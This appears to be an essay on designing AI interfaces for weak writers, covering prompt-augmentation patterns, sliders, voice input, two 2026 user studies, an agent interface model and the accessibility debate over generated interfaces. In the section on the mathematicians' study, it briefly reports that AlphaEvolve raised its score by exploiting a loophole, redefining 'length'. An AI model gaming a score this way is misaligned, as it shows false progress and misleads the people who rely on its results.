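With 20 people in each of the four cells, the team could expect to detect a 35-point gap, but they would need at least 100 per cell to confirm that the aids had narrowed it by 20 points. A team with a smaller budget will learn more by checking the transcripts for whether each request contained the necessary facts, whether the draft was good, and whether the user noticed its faults. If weaker writers send complete requests but accept faulty drafts, help with prompting won't do much for them.

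Testing only on staff would hide the problem. Most employees of a software company are probably strong writers, so the team would see success rise only from 75% to 80%, as in the top row, and might decide the aids were not worth building. If half the customers are weaker writers, success among all customers would rise from 57.5% to 72.5%. Staff also know what the product can do and the terms it uses. *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior*, which draws on more than 17,000 chatbot messages, found this kind of mismatch in schools, where teachers' tests of their chatbots did not reflect how other people later used them.

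## Choosing controls that reduce the need to write

In May 2023, Nielsen said he did not know the solution but guessed that it would be a hybrid interface. He wanted to add visible controls to the text box because they show people what they can do. People can then pick an option they recognize instead of describing it in writing. Usability specialists call this "recognition rather than recall", one of Nielsen's ten heuristics.

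Nielsen's example was Grammarly, a writing assistant whose users could either type a request to its AI or click buttons for a few common needs. He didn't think the design was great. A button spares the user from writing a request only if the designer has predicted what the user needs.

Smashing Magazine's *Design Patterns For AI Interfaces* (2025) also describes sliders, buttons, presets and templates replacing much of chat, because chatbots require users to put what they want into words, which is slow and difficult. Elsewhere on UX Tigers, Nielsen drops his earlier caution and presents reusing proven GUI techniques as the solution.

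### Six ways to improve a prompt

Nielsen uses the term "prompt augmentation" for features that help a user build or improve a prompt. In March 2025 he sorted the existing ones into six patterns, with most of his examples coming from image, video and voice generators.

| Pattern | What the user does | Difficulty it reduces | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style gallery | Picks a style from sample pictures or snippets of text | Not knowing what a style is called | The gallery lacks the right style, or the style suits the sample but not the user's subject |
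| Prompt rewrite | Types a short prompt and lets the AI expand it | Leaving out detail | The AI adds details the user doesn't want |
| Targeted prompt rewrite | Asks the AI to change one aspect of a prompt, such as the lighting | Knowing what to change but not how to describe it | The user still has to name the change, and the AI may add others |
| Related prompts | Clicks a suggested follow-up | Not thinking of a useful question | The suggestions build on a poor first prompt or miss the user's need |
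| Prompt builder | Chooses parts of the prompt from menus | Not knowing the options | The menus leave out what the user wants |
| Parametrization | Moves a slider | Describing how much of something to have | The user doesn't understand the label |

The prompt builder in Google's image generator Imagen seems to limit each menu to four choices, which makes the menus quick to use but restricts what people can ask for. An earlier version turned the word "London" into a menu that suggested large European cities, but someone who wanted Copenhagen could still type it.

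Nielsen's example of related prompts is the AI search engine Perplexity, whose chief executive said that user engagement doubled after it began suggesting follow-up questions. This shows that people click on suggestions, but not that they get better answers.

Nielsen typed an 11-word prompt into the image generator Leonardo, asking for a robot that looks puzzled because it doesn't understand the user's request. Leonardo expanded the prompt to 102 words, adding a chrome body, neon blue and orange accents, a wrinkled forehead and an electric blue background. Nielsen argues that a user who dislikes the chrome can simply change it, because editing text is much easier than writing it from scratch.

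But the rewrite also dropped the user's request, which was the reason for the robot's confusion. It asked for a style that was both "almost cartoonish" and photorealistic, and named three graphics programs. A weak reader would have to read all of this to find the part that needs changing.

Leonardo's targeted rewrite did better. Nielsen asked it to add dramatic lighting to his original prompt, and it returned a 41-word prompt that kept his request. It also gave the robot glowing LED eyes, which he had not asked for, and he didn't think the picture illustrated his idea well. A product that offers rewrites could make them easier to check by highlighting each addition and letting the user remove it with one click.

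Sliders avoid most of this reading if people understand the labels. In ChatGPT's Canvas editor, a slider sets a document's reading level, from "Kindergarten" to "Graduate school", which most people can interpret without help. ElevenLabs, a speech generator, has a slider for "stability". Nielsen found by trial and error that low stability makes a voice sound more excited, so he sets it to the minimum for a YouTube influencer and high for a business professional. The label seems to describe how the software works, but users want to know how the voice will sound. If the slider ran from "excited" to "calm", he would not have needed to experiment.

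Nielsen thinks prompt augmentation probably doesn't solve the problem. The features lower the barrier, but users have to find them and learn how they work, and may not look for features that most products lack. He says nobody knows whether the features mainly help beginners, but he suspects that experienced users will benefit too, since most people stop learning a system once they can get their work done.

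These aids improve the current prompt. Nielsen distinguishes them from features that explain a prompt's effects so that the user can write a better one next time. For example, a heat map can show which parts of a generated picture the word "blue" influenced. He cites a 56-person study of Diffusion Explainer, a research system in which people changed keywords and watched the picture change. They understood a prompt's effects better than people who read a static tutorial. But he found very few such features in commercial products and thought real progress might take ten years.

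### Talking instead of typing

Voice input spares people from spelling and typing, and lets them explain themselves over several attempts. Nielsen thinks this may help older users in particular. But people who speak may not know the right term or remember a fact, so a voice interface still needs to ask questions or show options.

Voice is also a poor way to receive a long answer. Nielsen has made this point about blind users, who have to listen through information that a sighted person could scan. It probably makes sense to let sighted people who write badly speak their requests and see the results on screen.

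A voice may reveal more about the speaker than a typed prompt does. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that a short biography of the user can make a model's answers worse. An accent might do the same, and the user cannot easily leave it out. A team that adds voice input should have people with different accents make the same requests, and compare the answers as well as the transcriptions.

### Tests with users

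DirectGPT (2023) was an early hybrid that let people edit parts of an AI's output directly and translated their actions into prompts. Two studies from 2026 compared visible controls with chat, using the same underlying AI model for both.

In *Bridging Gulfs in UI Generation through Semantic Guidance*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a tool for designing app screens. The user types a description, and the tool sorts it into labeled fields, such as the target user and the visual mood. It then flags empty fields and can suggest values for them, such as larger type if the target users are elderly. It also warns about contradictions, such as a screen that should be both minimalist and packed with information.

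The participants were 14 designers, software engineers and product managers. They used the tool and a chat interface to create screens from detailed requirements and from their own ideas, with at least three rounds of changes per task. The chat interface included a prompt rewrite feature, which made it a tougher competitor than an empty text box. These are their average ratings, out of seven:

| | Chat with prompt rewrite | Labeled fields |
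|---|---|---|
| Expressing what they wanted | 4.6 | 5.9 |
| Thinking the design through | 3.9 | 6.1 |
| Ease of making changes | 3.7 | 6.0 |
| Matching their goal | 4.9 | 5.6 |

Participants felt that the fields helped most with thinking and making changes, and less with getting a result that matched their goal. In interviews, eleven liked how the tool pointed out missing information. Five complained that the chat interface changed things they had not mentioned. One had asked for a change at the top of the screen and found different button colors at the bottom.

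The fields caused problems too. At first, some participants could not tell "Design Style" from "Visual Mood", and long descriptions lost some nuance when the tool split them up.

*DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) focuses on style. Its system has a language model answer the same prompt 30 times and records the model's internal activity each time. Principal component analysis, a statistical method, then finds the directions in which this activity varies most. The system turns up to three of these directions into sliders, and a second model names each one by comparing answers from its opposite ends. Moving a slider, such as "Formality", pushes the first model's internal activity in that direction while it writes, so the user can change the style without changing the prompt.

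Sixteen people revised five drafts, including a description of a thunderstorm and an urgent message about a software crash, once with the sliders and once by typing instructions. The median rating for mental demand was 2 out of 7 with the sliders and 5 with typing, and the average time per task was 3.2 minutes with the sliders and 5.7 with typing. Participants felt equally successful with both interfaces.

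All 16 participants agreed that the sliders offered changes they wanted, but 15 said they would not have thought to ask for those changes in a prompt. One wanted the storm to feel more uncomfortable and didn't know how to describe this, but liked the slider labeled "Dissonance". This supports Nielsen's case for recognition over recall, although people who have already seen the options may misjudge what they would have asked for.

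Participants had to rely on the sliders in that half of the study, and only 11 of the 16 preferred them overall, which could easily be chance. The study also did not compare the automatically discovered sliders with ones a designer had chosen, so a few well-chosen fixed sliders might work as well.

Neither study recruited low-literacy users. Park and colleagues tested professionals. All of Mallavarapu and Gu's participants had experience writing prompts, and 13 of them used AI for writing or editing every day. Visible controls might help weak writers more than they helped these participants, but weak writers might also be less likely to know what "Dissonance" means.

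The studies help a designer match controls to difficulties. Suppose a product drafts letters to landlords. Missing facts seem to do more harm than rough wording, so the product could have labeled fields for what is broken, when it broke and whether the tenant has already complained. A slider from "friendly" to "firm" could set the tone, and a text box could take anything the designer had not predicted. The product should also accept a spoken or typed account and fill in the fields from it, because a long form can be as discouraging as an empty box.

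### Finding out what to ask for

By March 2026, Nielsen considered prompt augmentation highly effective but temporary. He compared it to "training wheels on a text box" because it still assumes that people know what they want. In *Design Changing from Artifact-Production to Intent-Shaping*, published that May, he called a prompt the user's "first rough attempt to externalize intent."

In *A New AI*, Nielsen illustrates his alternative, intent by discovery, with Grok's image generator. He started with a 1950s robot serving burgers in a diner, then changed "1950s" to "futuristic". He clicked a color scheme he liked, and the system added a description of the colors to the prompt. After seeing the futuristic versions, he decided he preferred the 1950s robot.

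Nielsen suggests several other ways to reduce the need to write. An AI could show two versions and ask which is better, or ask whether a product launch should bring in revenue quickly or build the brand over time. It could also produce a draft with too much in it for the user to cut down. These are predictions, and he does not report tests of them.

The Google DeepMind study of eleven mathematicians provides some evidence that even highly literate experts have to discover their goals. AlphaEvolve improves programs according to a score, so its users have to define what counts as progress. Nielsen reports that this was often difficult even when the final goal was easy to state. A score that rewarded only a complete solution did not measure partial progress. In one discussion, a group came up with ideas for partial scores and penalties. In other cases, AlphaEvolve raised its score by exploiting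 a loophole, such as redefining "length", and the mathematicians learned what they had failed to specify.

The interface reduced the time lost to such mistakes by letting users try a short test and correct their instructions before a full run, which could take days. For one type of problem, AlphaEvolve drew a network of 30 points and the lines between them, which a mathematician could judge without reading the program that produced it. But people lost track of experiments that differed only slightly. A request to update one function also sometimes destroyed other code. Park and colleagues' participants had the same trouble with chat, which suggests users need a way to lock the parts they are happy with.

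Intent by discovery works best when people can judge the alternatives quickly. They can compare four pictures in a few seconds, but to compare four business plans they have to read them all. That may be worthwhile for a fluent reader who is unsure what they want, but for a weak reader it replaces difficult writing with difficult reading.

### Three layers

Nielsen's 2026 model for AI agents divides the interface into three layers. In the intent layer, the user states a goal by voice, text or other means, or confirms one the system has guessed. The orchestration layer shows the agent's plan before the agent does anything important, and afterwards lists what it changed and what the user can still undo. The direct-manipulation layer is a traditional GUI for making corrections.

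In an example based on Nielsen's request "Plan my Chicago trip", with some invented details, the agent finds a Tuesday meeting in the user's calendar and assumes it cannot be moved. It shows a timeline with flights, a hotel and the total price, and states it will not buy anything without permission. The user drags the return flight to Wednesday and approves the plan. The user can check the details the request left out without having to think of them beforehand.

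Nielsen also wants users to be able to see, correct and delete what the AI has stored about them, so they don't have to explain their preferences again in every session. He would make agents slow down before risky actions. For example, an agent would show a short countdown before transferring $500 from a personal account, but not before making the same transfer for a large company.

Nielsen says the mathematicians' study strongly supports the model, and he describes AlphaEvolve's dashboard as an early orchestration layer. The study supports showing people intermediate results, but his account mentions no comparison with a plain chat window. A plan full of assumptions, costs and permissions could be hard to read for someone at PIAAC Level 1. A timeline or a map would help, as would reading the plan aloud.

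### The dispute over generated interfaces

Nielsen has also proposed that AI should generate a different interface for every user. *Accessibility Has Failed* (Nielsen, 2024) argued that thirty years of accessibility work had left computers slow and unpleasant for disabled people, and that most companies could not afford to design and test for every disability. A generated interface could be designed for blind users to listen to, whereas a screen reader only reads a visual design aloud. It could also adjust the text to each person's reading level.

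Nielsen made a weaker claim about low-literacy users, because he thought companies could already help them by writing at an 8th-grade level. He estimated that this group made up about 40% of US adults, less than the half he cites in his essays on prompts.

Accessibility specialists objected strongly. Roselli (2024), in *Jakob Has Jumped the Shark*, pointed out that the AI would have to detect a person's disability and learn how to design for it from the same field that Nielsen said had failed. Another specialist, Per Axbom, who has worked on digital accessibility for more than 20 years, argued that many people depend on an interface staying the same. Support staff would struggle to help someone whose screen looked different from theirs, and rewritten text could omit or change safety information. Websites would also need to collect sensitive information about what each user can and cannot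 do.

In *Jakob Nielsen's problematic claims about accessibility*, Hidde saw no evidence that users wanted generated interfaces or that the technology could produce them, but considered testing with users clearly desirable and possible. In *We need to talk about Jakob*, May worried that executives would use the essay as an excuse to put off accessibility work. Roselli also quotes someone who did find generated interfaces appealing but was disappointed by how Nielsen dismissed the progress others had made.

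Nielsen came closest to replying a year later in *Hello AI Agents* (2025), where he wrote that he no longer believed generated interfaces were the solution to poor accessibility, though he did not address his critics' arguments. He now expected AI agents to solve the problem first, probably by 2027, by using websites on behalf of disabled people and presenting the information in a form that suits each person.

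This change of plan weakens some of the objections. People could tell one agent about their needs without revealing them to every website, and the agent could present everything in the same familiar way. But an agent can leave out a safety warning when it simplifies a text, and its user still has to tell it what to do.

In 2026 Nielsen again predicted generated interfaces, this time with sliders and other controls that appear for one task and then disappear. Axbom's point about predictability applies to these too. DimSteer already has a mild version of the problem. It offered "Vivid", "Sensational" and "Atmosphere" for a description of a night market, but "Vividness", "Sensory" and "Dissonance" for the thunderstorm. A designer could limit the confusion by keeping the names and positions of the main controls fixed and putting any generated ones in a separate area that people can ignore.
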